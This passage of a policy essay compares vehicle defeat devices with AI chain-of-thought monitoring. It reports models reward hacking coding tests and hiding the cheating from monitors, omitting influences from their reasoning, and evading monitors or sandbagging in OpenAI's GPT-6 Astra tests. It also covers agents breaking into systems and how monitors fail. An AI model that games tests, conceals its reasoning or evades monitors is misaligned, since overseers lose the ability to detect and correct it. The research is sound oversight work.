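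| Car | Main NOx control | Road emissions as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | NOx trap | 15 to 35 |
| Volkswagen Passat | Urea solution | 5 to 20 |
| BMW X5 | Urea solution | At or below 1 on most routes |

The BMW drove in the same traffic with the same kind of instruments, so neither faulty equipment nor an impossible standard could easily explain the other two results. But the researchers could not tell from three cars why the Volkswagens polluted so much, and they did not accuse the company of cheating.

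### The threat that produced an admission

For more than a year Volkswagen blamed its cars' high road emissions on technical problems and unusual driving conditions. In December 2014 it recalled about 500,000 cars in the United States for a software update that it said would fix the problem. California's Air Resources Board retested the cars from May 2015, varying the test conditions to find the cause, and found that the update had helped only a little. Volkswagen later admitted that the update had also made the software better at detecting tests. Its engineers had suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on the road and wearing out their soot filters, so they added the steering-wheel check.

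The two regulators then told Volkswagen they would not approve its 2016 diesel models until it could explain the emissions. On 3 September 2015 the company admitted it had installed a defeat device. The EPA and California made the case public on 18 September.

Withholding approval worked where 15 months of questions had not, for fairly clear reasons. The regulators did not yet have to prove anything in court, because the manufacturer was the one that needed a certificate. Volkswagen could not sell the new cars without it, so it began losing sales at once and would have lost more with every week of delay. This worked only because US certificates cover a single model year. A regulator that approves a product indefinitely has no later approval to withhold.

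The EPA had certified Volkswagen's diesels for seven model years, and it learned of the problem by luck, from a small research project with a different aim.

### What it cost Volkswagen and the public

The software was in 11 million cars worldwide and about 590,000 in the United States, including larger models that the EPA added in November 2015. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx in normal driving.

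In 2016 Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion in the United States, mostly to buy back cars or compensate their owners. The next year it pleaded guilty and paid a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil settlements, according to CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating*. *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak*, in the Norwegian engineering magazine Teknisk Ukeblad, puts the company's total payments at more than €32 billion, mainly in the United States, although most of the cars were in Europe.

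In 2017, American courts sentenced the Volkswagen engineer James Liang to 40 months in prison and the manager Oliver Schmidt to seven years. German courts took much longer. Rupert Stadler, the former head of Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi, received a suspended sentence in 2023 after confessing. In May 2025, a court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers and sentenced two of them to prison, one for four and a half years. The trial of Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's chief executive at the time of the scandal, began in September 2024 but soon stopped because of his health.

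Estimates of the damage to health depend on models of how pollution spreads and how many deaths it causes. Barrett and colleagues (2015) estimated that the excess NOx from Volkswagen's US cars would cause about 59 early deaths, with a plausible range of 10 to 150. A later study by some of the same researchers estimated that the cars sold in Germany alone would cause about 1,200 early deaths in Europe, because there were far more of these cars and more people lived near them.

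Alexander and Schwandt (2022) used more direct evidence, comparing American counties where many people had bought the cheating cars with counties where few had. A 10% increase in car exhaust caused by these cars raised the rate of low birth weight by 1.9% and of acute asthma attacks in children by 8%. Buyers did not know the cars were dirty, so health-conscious families had no reason to avoid counties with many of them, which removes a common problem with such comparisons.

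### Other manufacturers, and Cummins again

A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA wrote to all manufacturers to say it would add checks for defeat devices to its tests, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. An EPA official told reporters that the agency would not tell manufacturers what the new checks were.

In *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-duty Diesel Passenger Cars*, Besch, Chalagalla and Carder measured Fiat Chrysler's 2015 Jeeps at four to eight times the emissions limit in town and on country roads, and its Ram 1500 pickups at up to about 25 times the limit on highways. In 2017 the EPA accused the company of failing to disclose at least eight auxiliary emission control devices. Fiat Chrysler settled the civil claims in 2019 for about $800 million, and its US subsidiary pleaded guilty in 2022 and agreed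 to pay about $300 million more. Daimler, the maker of Mercedes, settled similar claims in 2020 for $1.5 billion.

Cummins, which had signed the 1998 settlement, also faced regulators again in 2019, when the EPA and California questioned its application for approval of a new pickup engine. In January 2024 the government announced that Cummins would pay $1.675 billion, the largest civil penalty ever under the Clean Air Act, and spend several hundred million dollars more on repairs and on offsetting the pollution. The government alleged that about 630,000 Ram pickups from model years 2013 to 2019 had defeat devices, and that about 330,000 later ones had auxiliary devices that Cummins had not disclosed. The company did not admit wrongdoing.

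The penalty was about $1,700 per truck, compared with $64 per engine in 1998. The first settlement clearly did not deter Cummins permanently. But the disclosure rule was useful, because it let the government bring a claim over a third of the trucks without having to argue about whether the software was justified.

### Taking the test onto the road

Testing cars on real roads makes cheating harder because the drive no longer follows a fixed pattern that the software can detect. These tests use a portable emissions measurement system, which consists of gas analysers in or behind the car, a flow meter on the exhaust pipe and a satellite receiver that records the route.

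European officials had known for years that they needed a road test. ICCT (2014) collected measurements from 15 diesel cars over 97 trips and 6,400 kilometres, and found that NOx emissions averaged about seven times the limit under Euro 6, then the newest European standard. Members of the working group already drafting an EU road test supplied most of the data on European vehicles.

Germany's environment agency published estimates in 2017 that show how little the laboratory limits had achieved. All figures are in milligrams of NOx per kilometre:

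| Standard for diesel cars | Laboratory limit | Average on German roads | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro 4 (2005) | 250 | 674 | 2.7 |
| Euro 5 (2009) | 180 | 906 | 5.0 |
| Euro 6 (2014), before the road test | 80 | 507 | 6.3 |

Between Euro 4 and Euro 5, legislators cut the limit by more than a quarter and emissions on the road rose by a third.

The EU's Real Driving Emissions test became compulsory for new types of car in September 2017. It takes 90 to 120 minutes in ordinary traffic, divided about equally between town, country and motorway driving. The road limit is the laboratory limit multiplied by a "conformity factor". This factor is supposed to allow for the larger measurement error of portable instruments, but the first one was set high enough to also give manufacturers time to redesign their cars.

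| Applies to all new cars from | Conformity factor | Road limit for diesels (mg/km) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 2.1 | 168 |
| January 2021 | 1.43 | 114 |
| September 2024 | 1.1 | 88 |

Diesels approved under this test are much cleaner. Independent measurements have generally put their average emissions on the road near or below the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams, down from around 500. The road test probably caused most of this drop, because earlier Euro 6 cars had to meet the same laboratory limit but far exceeded it on the road. Prosecutions of manufacturers, falling diesel sales and city bans on older diesels in the same years may also have contributed.

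Road tests cover only set ranges of temperature, altitude and driving style, so a manufacturer could still design a car that is clean only within those ranges. In principle, the car's software could even look for signs of the measuring equipment. Authorities have therefore added checks that the software is less likely to detect. One is remote sensing, in which a roadside device shines a beam of light through the exhaust of each passing car while a camera reads the number plate. Thousands of these readings can show that a model pollutes too much, although a single reading is weak evidence about any one car.

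EU countries must also test cars already on sale, one for every 40,000 new registrations, and independent laboratories may run their own tests. Euro 7, which the EU adopted in 2024, requires sensors that monitor a car's emissions throughout its life. AI developers similarly need tests that a model cannot recognise, because some models can detect when they are being tested.

### Cold weather and the meaning of a purpose

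The EU's definition of a defeat device copies the American one almost word for word, but courts have disagreed about what it means. The dispute concerns designs much less blatant than Volkswagen's. Many diesels reduced the amount of exhaust they fed back into the engine when the outdoor temperature was outside a set range, known as a thermal window. Manufacturers said that feeding back the full amount in the cold would leave harmful deposits in the engine.

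Germany's vehicle authority approved the update that Volkswagen installed in Europe to remove its original cheat, but the update contained one such window. The emissions controls worked fully only between 15 and 33°C. In July 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that this was a defeat device, because temperatures below 15°C are normal in much of Europe. A manufacturer could rely on the exception for engine protection only if the device prevented an immediate risk of damage that would make the car dangerous to drive. Even then, the exception could not cover a device that had to operate for most of the year. In March 2023 the court added that buyers may be entitled to compensation even if the manufacturer was only negligent.

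These rulings put the legality of a large part of Europe's diesel fleet in doubt. The ICCT reviewed tests of Euro 5 and Euro 6 diesels designed before the road test was introduced, including 1,400 tests that government authorities had carried out under controlled conditions. It classed 85% of the government tests on Euro 5 vehicles as "suspicious", meaning that a prohibited device was likely. The ICCT inferred this from high emissions, which do not prove what the software did.

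A British court has since ruled the other way. About 1.6 million people sued carmakers in London over designs of this kind, and the trial covered 20 sample vehicles made by Mercedes, Ford, Nissan, Renault and Peugeot-Citroën. The High Court's *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), a summary of the judgment of 10 July, explains that a defeat device must sense the test, or its boundaries, and that someone must have intended the emissions controls to work differently when it does. It was not enough to show that the controls worked less well outside the test. The judge rejected most of the allegations but upheld a few, including one about a coolant temperature device that Mercedes had removed in December 2015.

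Leigh Day (2026), a law firm for the claimants, objected that the judge had used Britain's departure from the EU to disregard several leading decisions of the Court of Justice. Under a broader definition, the judge would have found defeat devices in cars from every manufacturer on trial. But most of the allegations would still have failed, partly because the claimants had not proved that the devices made the emission controls less effective. The judge said that road and laboratory tests are hard to interpret, and that no method of isolating the effect of a single setting was entirely satisfactory. Outsiders can therefore find the effect of a piece of software almost as hard to prove as the intent behind it.

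In October the judge refused permission to appeal, so the claimants must ask the Court of Appeal directly, according to Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026). At a second trial, on damages, Mercedes argued that it owes its customers nothing because they lost nothing, as Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing* reported.

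### Why Europe acted later

The European Commission's own research centre published road measurements in 2011 that showed diesel cars emitting well above the limits, and it warned about defeat devices in 2013. The delay in Europe had more to do with who could act on this evidence, and who wanted to, than with a lack of it.

In the EU, a manufacturer could choose which country's authority would approve a car, and often paid a private laboratory to run the tests. Only the authority that had granted an approval could withdraw it, so a strict country could do little about a lenient one. The European Commission could not fine carmakers or order a recall until new rules took effect in September 2020. Approvals did not need annual renewal, and manufacturers did not have to give authorities a detailed account of their emission software until 2016. In the US, the EPA and California had their own laboratories,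 could demand this information, and required manufacturers to renew approvals each year.

European governments also had more to lose. Diesels made up about half of new cars in the EU but at most a few percent in the United States, and European governments had encouraged them with lower fuel taxes because they emit less carbon dioxide. Germany and France also had large domestic manufacturers to protect. Ignorance cannot explain the member states' decision in October 2015, a month after the scandal broke, to choose looser conformity factors for the road test than the Commission had proposed. It was also politically easier for American officials to punish a foreign company that sold few cars in their country, although their cases against Fiat Chrysler and Cummins suggest this was not the main reason they acted.

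### American enforcement in retreat

Since 2025 the United States has moved away from punishing one kind of defeat device, the kind that mechanics and parts sellers install after a truck leaves the factory to give it more power, reduce fuel use or avoid expensive repairs. The problem is on the scale of Volkswagen's. A 2020 EPA study cited by CBS News found that owners had removed the emission controls from about 550,000 diesel pickups over a decade, and that the trucks had emitted 570,000 tons of excess NOx.

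In January 2026 the Justice Department ordered prosecutors to drop all pending criminal cases over the sale of such devices. It relied on a defence lawyer's argument that because the law doesn't require anyone to maintain the diagnostic software involved, tampering with it can only be a civil offence. An internal EPA memo contradicted this argument. In July President Trump pardoned nine people convicted of these crimes. *Trump issues Clean Air Act pardons for diesel mechanics* (Guillén, 2026) reports that one of them was connected to the sale or installation of more than 250,000 devices, and that the EPA had begun its campaign against tampering during Trump's first term.

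The same month, the EPA proposed to loosen its rules for trucks. At present, a truck's power or speed is restricted when its urea tank runs dry, which gives drivers a strong reason to refill it. The proposal would end this restriction but keep the numerical NOx limits. NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026), from a coalition of environmental groups, estimates that if 2% of heavy vehicles ran without urea, the extra pollution would cause 16,200 to 37,300 early deaths by 2055. The 2% is an assumption and the groups oppose the proposal, but NOx limits do little to reduce pollution if trucks can run normally when their emission controls aren't working.

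The Clean Air Act still bans defeat devices, and the EPA can still seek civil penalties. Will Humble, a former head of Arizona's health department, says in *Enforcement rollback, Trump pardons for diesel ‘defeat devices’ raise pollution concern* (Reichley, 2026) that the change in enforcement is discretionary and leaves the regulations as they were. A later administration could resume prosecutions without a new law, but it could not undo the pardons.

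## Where AI reasoning differs from the four precedents

Flight recorders, ledgers, credit notices and exhaust all give regulators something fairly stable to inspect. A chain of thought, by contrast, is part of how a model works out its answer, and nobody can check it directly against the computation that produced it. It can become misleading without anyone intending it, and may become less informative as models improve.

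### Pressure on the text can change the reasoning

An error in a flight recorder's altitude reading does not move the aircraft, whereas each token in a chain of thought becomes input for the next one. A developer who trains a model to write different reasoning may therefore also change how it reasons, which could be an improvement. The danger is that the training changes only the wording and leaves the underlying reasoning as it was.

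*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks and rewarded it when its code passed a set of tests. The model found flaws in the tests that let it pass without doing the work. A weaker model caught 95% of the main cheats when it could read the chain of thought, compared with 60% when it saw only the actions.

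The researchers then lowered the reward whenever this monitor spotted an intention to cheat. A little of this training helped, but with more of it the model kept cheating without writing about it, so the monitor no longer caught the cheating. They advised developers not to put strong pressure on the chain of thought, although this means giving up an easy way to improve a model's behaviour, a sacrifice they called the "monitorability tax".

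Other researchers applied similar pressure and found that the reasoning stayed readable. Experiments from 2026 suggest that the results differ because reasoning stays readable only if the text that earns the reward can still describe the computation the task needs. Suppose a model can pass its tests only by cheating. Rewarding it for writing in capital letters does no harm, because it can describe its cheating in capitals. But if it is rewarded for never mentioning cheating, it has to either fail the tests or leave the cheating out of the text.

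In one of these experiments, models tracked a series of coin flips, and a length penalty led them to use abbreviations that no longer clearly showed what they were tracking. In another, models had to write code with a hidden weakness. Monitorability collapsed when the two rewards conflicted but otherwise stayed high. The conflicting rewards also took much more training to have an effect, which may explain why some earlier studies found no effect.

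Banning certain content from the reasoning is therefore riskier than regulating its form. If a lending model predicts defaults better by using people's ethnic origin, and it is penalized for mentioning ethnic origin, it may keep using it without mentioning it, much as Citibank's employees left it out of their notices.

Developers can also apply such pressure by accident. OpenAI disclosed that during training it had mistakenly graded the chains of thought of several models, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It expects that enough such pressure would reduce monitorability. Anthropic has reported a similar accident.

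The precedents also have this problem to some extent. Pilots' unions feared that recording would make crews less open, and a monotonicity constraint changes a credit model's calculation as well as the notice. Training can likewise change both a model's reasoning and its written chain of thought when better text requires better thinking, for example by rewarding each correct step of a mathematical proof. So pressure on the text is not always harmful, but a regulator would need to know a lot about a model's training to tell whether it was.

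### No instrument shows the true reasoning

A laboratory can check an exhaust analyser by feeding it gas of known composition. Nobody can check a test of faithfulness this way, because no model's true reasoning is known in advance. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) acknowledges that many monitoring techniques are new and have limits that researchers understand poorly.

Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, usually by asking a model the same question with and without a hint. If the hint changes the answer, it must have influenced the model, and the researchers can check whether the chain of thought mentions it. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) used six kinds of hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the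 time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

The researchers also trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring let them earn full marks for wrong answers. The models learned to use the flaw on more than 99% of questions, but in most of the settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time, even though nobody had penalised them for mentioning it. The models could use most of these hints without working through any steps, which makes the results less worrying. METR's monitor, by contrast, could usually detect that a model had used a clue even when the model did not mention it.

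Li and colleagues, whose panel of graders accepted so many wrong analyses of computer code, also tested whether one model's internal activity matched its reasoning text. They fed the 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek the 200 analyses it had written and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect from the network's internal activity whether an analysis contained a given step, such as identifying a security flaw. The probe ranked a random analysis with the step above a random one without it between 84% and 98% of the time, depending on the step.

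A classifier that saw only the text did about as well as the probe, so the probe may have detected nothing more than the words the model had just read. When the researchers suppressed the internal signal that the probe had found for identifying a flaw, the model changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with between 5 and 11 when they suppressed random signals. This is some evidence that the signal affects the answer, but the probe is still far from reliable enough for an inspector to use.

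Their second study used hints that cited an authority. A monitor correctly identified which answers the hints had changed, but a simple rule based only on the final answers did equally well, so the reasoning text added nothing. Seven methods of searching the network for a compact mechanism behind the behaviour all failed, which may mean only that the mechanism is spread widely.

Human judgement is not a firm standard either. A second expert graded the security analyses using the same evidence as the panel, and agreement between the two human experts scored 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The panel's agreement with either expert scored about 0.15.

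The best reply is that an inspector needs to see only the reasoning that a harmful act requires, and a model has to write that reasoning out when the task is hard. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which models had to solve a secret mathematics problem alongside ordinary programming work without a monitor noticing. OpenAI chose problems that took GPT-6 Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens of output, so the model could not solve them without writing out its reasoning. Astra solved them, but a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions and was looking for unrelated mathematics caught it every time. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, almost completely failed some problems that it could usually solve when they were its only task.

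OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) supports the same reply. It found that reading the chain of thought can be far more effective than watching only a model's actions and outputs, and that longer reasoning is easier to monitor.

The reply is limited, however, because a model may write out the innocent parts of a hard task and omit the one short step that would reveal the harm, just as an embezzler can do honest sums on paper without writing down their dishonest purpose. The mathematics test did not cover this case, because the secret task itself needed long written work. This limit matters more the more a model can do without writing, and that amount is growing.

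### Concealment that nobody planned

Volkswagen's engineers decided to cheat and wrote software to do it, so prosecutors could look for the people responsible. A model can learn to leave things out of its reasoning even if nobody at the company wanted it to. For example, the OpenAI researchers who penalised a model for mentioning cheating in its reasoning were trying to stop the cheating.

OpenAI saw a related effect in GPT-6 Astra. In one test, OpenAI instructed the model to break into a decoy system, because it rarely did so unprompted. In some runs, OpenAI also told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning but not its actions. The monitor had caught every break-in without this warning, but with it, Astra wrote much less reasoning and the monitor missed some, even though OpenAI had not asked the model to hide anything. A similar warning made little difference in another test, where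 OpenAI asked the model to underperform. Nobody knows whether the first result reflects anything like an intention, and a court could hardly settle the question.

Many of the heaviest penalties in the precedents, such as those for false certification under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, depend on what people knew or intended. The High Court required intent in the London diesel case and, by analogy, a developer that accidentally trained a model to conceal its reasoning would have a good defence.

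O'Keefe and Winter argue in *Suspicious Minds* (2026) that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability. They begin with an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's internal agents broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They call the incident a "conspiracy", which in criminal law implies an agreement to commit a crime, but it is unclear who in such a case could have had the necessary state of mind.

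But neither the American definition of a defeat device nor Regulation B's duty to give accurate reasons depends on intent, and in the EU negligence can be enough for car buyers to claim compensation.

Developers also affect the outcome by choosing the architecture, whether to grade the reasoning text, and whether to release a model after seeing its test results. Since Baker and colleagues published their findings in 2025, it has been hard for a developer to claim it could not have foreseen what heavy training pressure on the text might do. Intent is a poor basis for liability here, but negligence and recklessness still fit reasonably well.

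### GPT-6 Astra and the loss of monitorability

Flight recorders stayed accurate as aircraft became faster and more complex. AI reasoning may become less readable as models improve, because a more capable model can do more without writing anything down. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is the clearest case so far.

Six months earlier, OpenAI had been optimistic. Its *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested 13 models for chain-of-thought controllability, the ability to follow instructions about how to write their reasoning while still doing the task. The test suite has more than 13,000 problems, paired with instructions such as using only lower-case letters or avoiding certain words in the reasoning. The leading models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking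 the instruction, but continued to break it. OpenAI took this as a sign that models would also struggle to disguise their reasoning from a monitor, and described the test as an early warning.

Astra's results changed that picture. The system card compares reasoning texts of similar length, because long ones are harder to control. AISI also ran its own tests before the release:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
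|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reasoning that followed the instruction, in texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| AISI: reasoning that followed the instruction | n/a | 48% | 93% |
| AISI: length of mathematics problem solved half the time without written reasoning | n/a | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

In the last row, a problem's length is the time a person would need to solve it. AISI cautioned that Astra's figure may be too high, because some of the problems might have been in the model's training data.

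In one of OpenAI's examples of the new control, the company asked three models a trivia question and told them to think about anything else. The two older models discussed the instruction and then worked on the question anyway. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and dust in the air, and still gave the right answer. So the written reasoning can have nothing to do with the answer. The question was easy enough to need no written reasoning, though, so the example doesn't show that Astra could hide a complicated plan.

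Astra was also harder than Sol to monitor through its reasoning when there was no instruction to hide anything. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to Astra's shorter chains of thought, which leave out information the monitor needs and are more often empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length, the gap largely closed in three test settings but not in two others. In one of those two, which involved health questions, an added piece of information shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that seemed independent of that information. In some coding tasks, Astra described working around a restriction as routine code cleanup, while Sol more often described it openly as a bypass.

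Astra's actions gave monitors more evidence than Sol's did, but only part of this was a real improvement. In two settings, Astra's final answers acknowledged outside influences more openly. In a third, where OpenAI had told both models to leak information secretly, Astra scored better only because it hid the information less skilfully. A monitor that saw both reasoning and actions generally did worse on Astra than on Sol.

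OpenAI also instructed Astra to misbehave without being noticed. When monitors read only the models' reasoning, Astra escaped detection much more often than Sol. Monitors that were designed for the test and also saw Astra's actions caught nearly all of the attempted sabotage. But OpenAI concluded that it would probably not reliably catch Astra if it secretly tried to underperform on tests. The company found no sign that Astra can conceal complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text.

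AISI reported that Astra writes in a more compressed style than its predecessors. People could generally follow it, but more of its phrases had no clear meaning. AISI did not test whether Astra could evade monitors and did not have time to finish testing the model as an agent.

### The dispute over recurrent depth

In the days before the release, the news site The Information reported that Astra used recurrent depth, a design in which a model passes the same input through some of its layers several times before writing the next piece of text. Suppose a model has 60 layers and runs 20 of them three times. The input then goes through the equivalent of 100 layers in sequence, so the model can do about two-thirds more reasoning before it has to write anything. The repeated layers use the same stored numbers each time, so the extra passes don't make the model larger.

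The report alarmed many safety researchers. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as writing that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be "violating one of the few redlines" in the industry. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, called the design "potentially reckless".

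OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He said the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of that in GPT-4, a 2023 model. If so, Astra is still far from a recurrent network whose unwritten reasoning can grow with the length of the text. Some critics said they were relieved, but outsiders could not check Pachocki's claim because OpenAI had not published the architecture.

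Several of the experts Kahn spoke to were less worried about Astra than about the precedent. If OpenAI normalises the technique, its competitors may copy it and take it further, until a model's reasoning is completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, made the same point to Pachocki. TNW (2026), a technology news site, noted that people on both sides of the argument had co-written the 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues, which warned about architectures of this type. The paper set no limit on depth against which Astra could be judged.

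### What caused the decline

The Stack, another technology news site, reported that OpenAI was confident that architecture changes had not caused the drop in monitorability. The company pointed out that models that control their reasoning well also tend to work well without written reasoning. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, the machine learning writer Raschka (2026) also rejected recurrent depth as the explanation. He thinks stronger models need less written reasoning because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less.

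Two months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined the causes more broadly. It used two proxies for monitorability, which were how well a model performs without a chain of thought and how well it controls one. Reinforcement learning, which rewards results, and training on text written by other models can both increase a model's control over its chain of thought. Some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, as does lower perplexity in the base model (the model before this later training).

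Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Lowering perplexity is the basic aim of the first stage of training, so the study ties the decline to what developers are trying hardest to improve. OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent, although it called both measures imperfect.

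In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that lower perplexity is associated with a greater ability to reason without writing the steps down. Draganover adds that architectural improvements can increase this ability further, citing Astra's reported design as an example, and asks all the leading companies to publish how perplexity relates to this ability in their own models, as OpenAI has done.

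Critics doubt that growing capability fully explains Astra's jump from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes. That increase would take more than three years at Redwood Research's estimated doubling time of 373 days, yet OpenAI released both models in 2026. The gap is too large to ignore, although the comparison is rough because Redwood used different tasks and Astra's figure may be inflated.

In the March study, the controllability of a small open model fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI's researchers later found that Astra's had risen during the same stage. They were still looking for the reason. Critics add that the losses are concentrated in tests where a model might have something to hide, such as destructive actions. But that pattern also fits OpenAI's explanation, because deleting a file takes little reasoning.

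Outsiders cannot easily test whether Astra's results come from its architecture or from better text prediction, because OpenAI doesn't offer the public a version with its reasoning switched off. The November study suggests that architecture can matter, but it does not show how much recurrent depth contributed to Astra's results. If OpenAI is mostly right that better text prediction explains them, regulators face a harder problem. A rule could restrict a risky architecture with fairly little harm to AI progress, but a rule against better text prediction would stop much of that progress.

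### Anthropic, Google and the wider trend

Astra shares its high controllability with some Claude models. In the research behind OpenAI's March report, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 controlled its reasoning only 2.7% of the time, but later Claude models scored well above OpenAI's models until Astra caught up. Anthropic's largest models usually have more control than its smaller ones. Scores have not risen steadily, since Claude Mythos Preview scored higher than the later Mythos 5.1 on one version of the test. Anthropic accidentally graded reasoning during training, which may have contributed to the high scores, but nobody has shown that it did.

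Google DeepMind's best-known evidence comes from research papers. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) found that models could obscure their intentions only with substantial help, such as detailed strategies written by people or repeated practice against the monitor. Those were 2025 models, and Astra needed much less help. The opaque serial depth of Gemma 3 27B reveals little about Google's most capable models, because those are much larger.

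These companies' figures cannot be used to rank them because they use different tests, prompts and lengths of reasoning. AISI can make better comparisons because it tests models from several developers before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) draws on that testing and reports that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026), published with the report on 2 December, argues that oversight matters all the more because developers cannot yet guarantee that their models will behave as intended.

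The decline may be partly reversible. Astra's monitorability mostly recovered when it wrote more, so a developer could restore some of it by making the model reason at greater length, which takes more time and computing power. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes an extra training stage in which the reward rises with how much a reader could learn about the model's answer from its chain of thought. This stage uses no monitor, so the model can't be rewarded for fooling one.

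Researchers tested the method on three models whose reasoning had deliberately been made less monitorable. One model's reasoning had been compressed, another model had been trained against a monitor, and the third had been trained on artificial documents. Monitorability improved in all three. This is promising, but repairing a deliberately damaged test model is easier than keeping a leading commercial model monitorable. The method also rewards the reasoning text directly, which OpenAI tries to avoid, and text that predicts the answer well may not reveal everything that influenced the answer.

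### What still carries over

A chain of thought can be worth keeping even if it is only partly faithful, because it can still show investigators where to look. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI and outside evaluators pieced together what the agents had done largely by reading their chains of thought, and Wildeford told Kahn that they had few other ways to do it. Investigators use cockpit recordings in the same way, although pilots can be mistaken and leave things unsaid.

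Examiners need the original text of an AI's reasoning, much as they need brokers' original records. Li and colleagues distinguish this raw text from the summary a company may release in its place and from the explanation it shows to users. Each step away from the original can remove doubts and changes of mind, or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. During AISI's tests of Astra, even the summaries were often unavailable, with up to 80% missing in long simulated cyberattacks.

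Inspectors can also examine an AI agent's actions, which are more like exhaust gas than its chain of thought is. They can record the files it opens and the commands it runs without relying on its own account. They can then compare these records with its reasoning, as an examiner would compare a lender's decisions with its stated reasons to catch invented ones. In OpenAI's sabotage tests, monitors that saw Astra's actions did far better than those that read only its reasoning. Actions are less useful for detecting a model that deliberately underperforms, because an intentional failure can look just like an unintentional one.

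Repeated approval, as with American emissions certificates, also suits AI reasoning better than Europe's old system of open-ended approval, because assessments of models can become outdated within months. For example, OpenAI's reassuring view in March 2026 of how well models could control their reasoning was out of date by September.

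## Writing the duty: what to require of AI developers

A law on readable reasoning must specify what developers have to do. It could require them to keep records of the reasoning, report measurements of it, reach a minimum score on a test, avoid certain training practices, or keep a model's architecture within set limits. Similar rules in aviation, finance, credit and vehicle emissions show how each of these requirements is likely to fail.

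| Duty | Closest precedent | What went wrong there |
|---|---|---|
| Keep reasoning records | Cockpit voice recorders and brokers' messages | Recorders overwrote the audio before anyone asked for it, and bankers moved to WhatsApp |
| Report indicators | Reasons for credit refusals | Lenders chose their own methods, which could give different answers, and outsiders rarely checked them |
| Reach a minimum score | Emissions limits | Cars recognised the test |
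| Avoid named training practices | The ban on defeat devices | Regulators missed software that manufacturers had not disclosed |
| Limit the architecture | The CFPB's warning against credit models too complex to explain | The agency withdrew the warning after three years |

### What speaks for each duty

A duty to keep records interferes least with a model, because the developer only has to save text the model writes anyway. Without the original text, nobody can check whether the developer has met its other duties or investigate an incident properly. But a record-keeping rule does not affect the quality of the text, so a developer could comply by storing gibberish.

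Requiring developers to report indicators of readability would show whether it is declining, and would cost them little. But if developers choose their own tests, their results will probably be hard to compare. Blattner and Spiess found a similar problem in credit, where the explanation tools they tested often disagreed.

Requiring a minimum score is a direct way to require a good result, but it also gives developers the strongest reason to train for the test. A car maker that does this ends up with a dirty car that passes. A developer that rewards a model for getting past a monitor may teach it to leave its plans out of its written reasoning, as OpenAI's 2025 experiment showed. A minimum score for the form of the reasoning, such as its legibility, is safer than one for its content.

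A ban on training rewards that depend on the reasoning text would address the best-documented cause of concealment. But outsiders cannot see how a company trained its model, and developers have graded reasoning by accident. A strict ban would give a company that discovers such a mistake a reason not to report it. American emissions law suggests a better approach: require disclosure and treat an omission as a violation in itself. A similar rule for AI could require developers to declare every reward that depended on the reasoning text.

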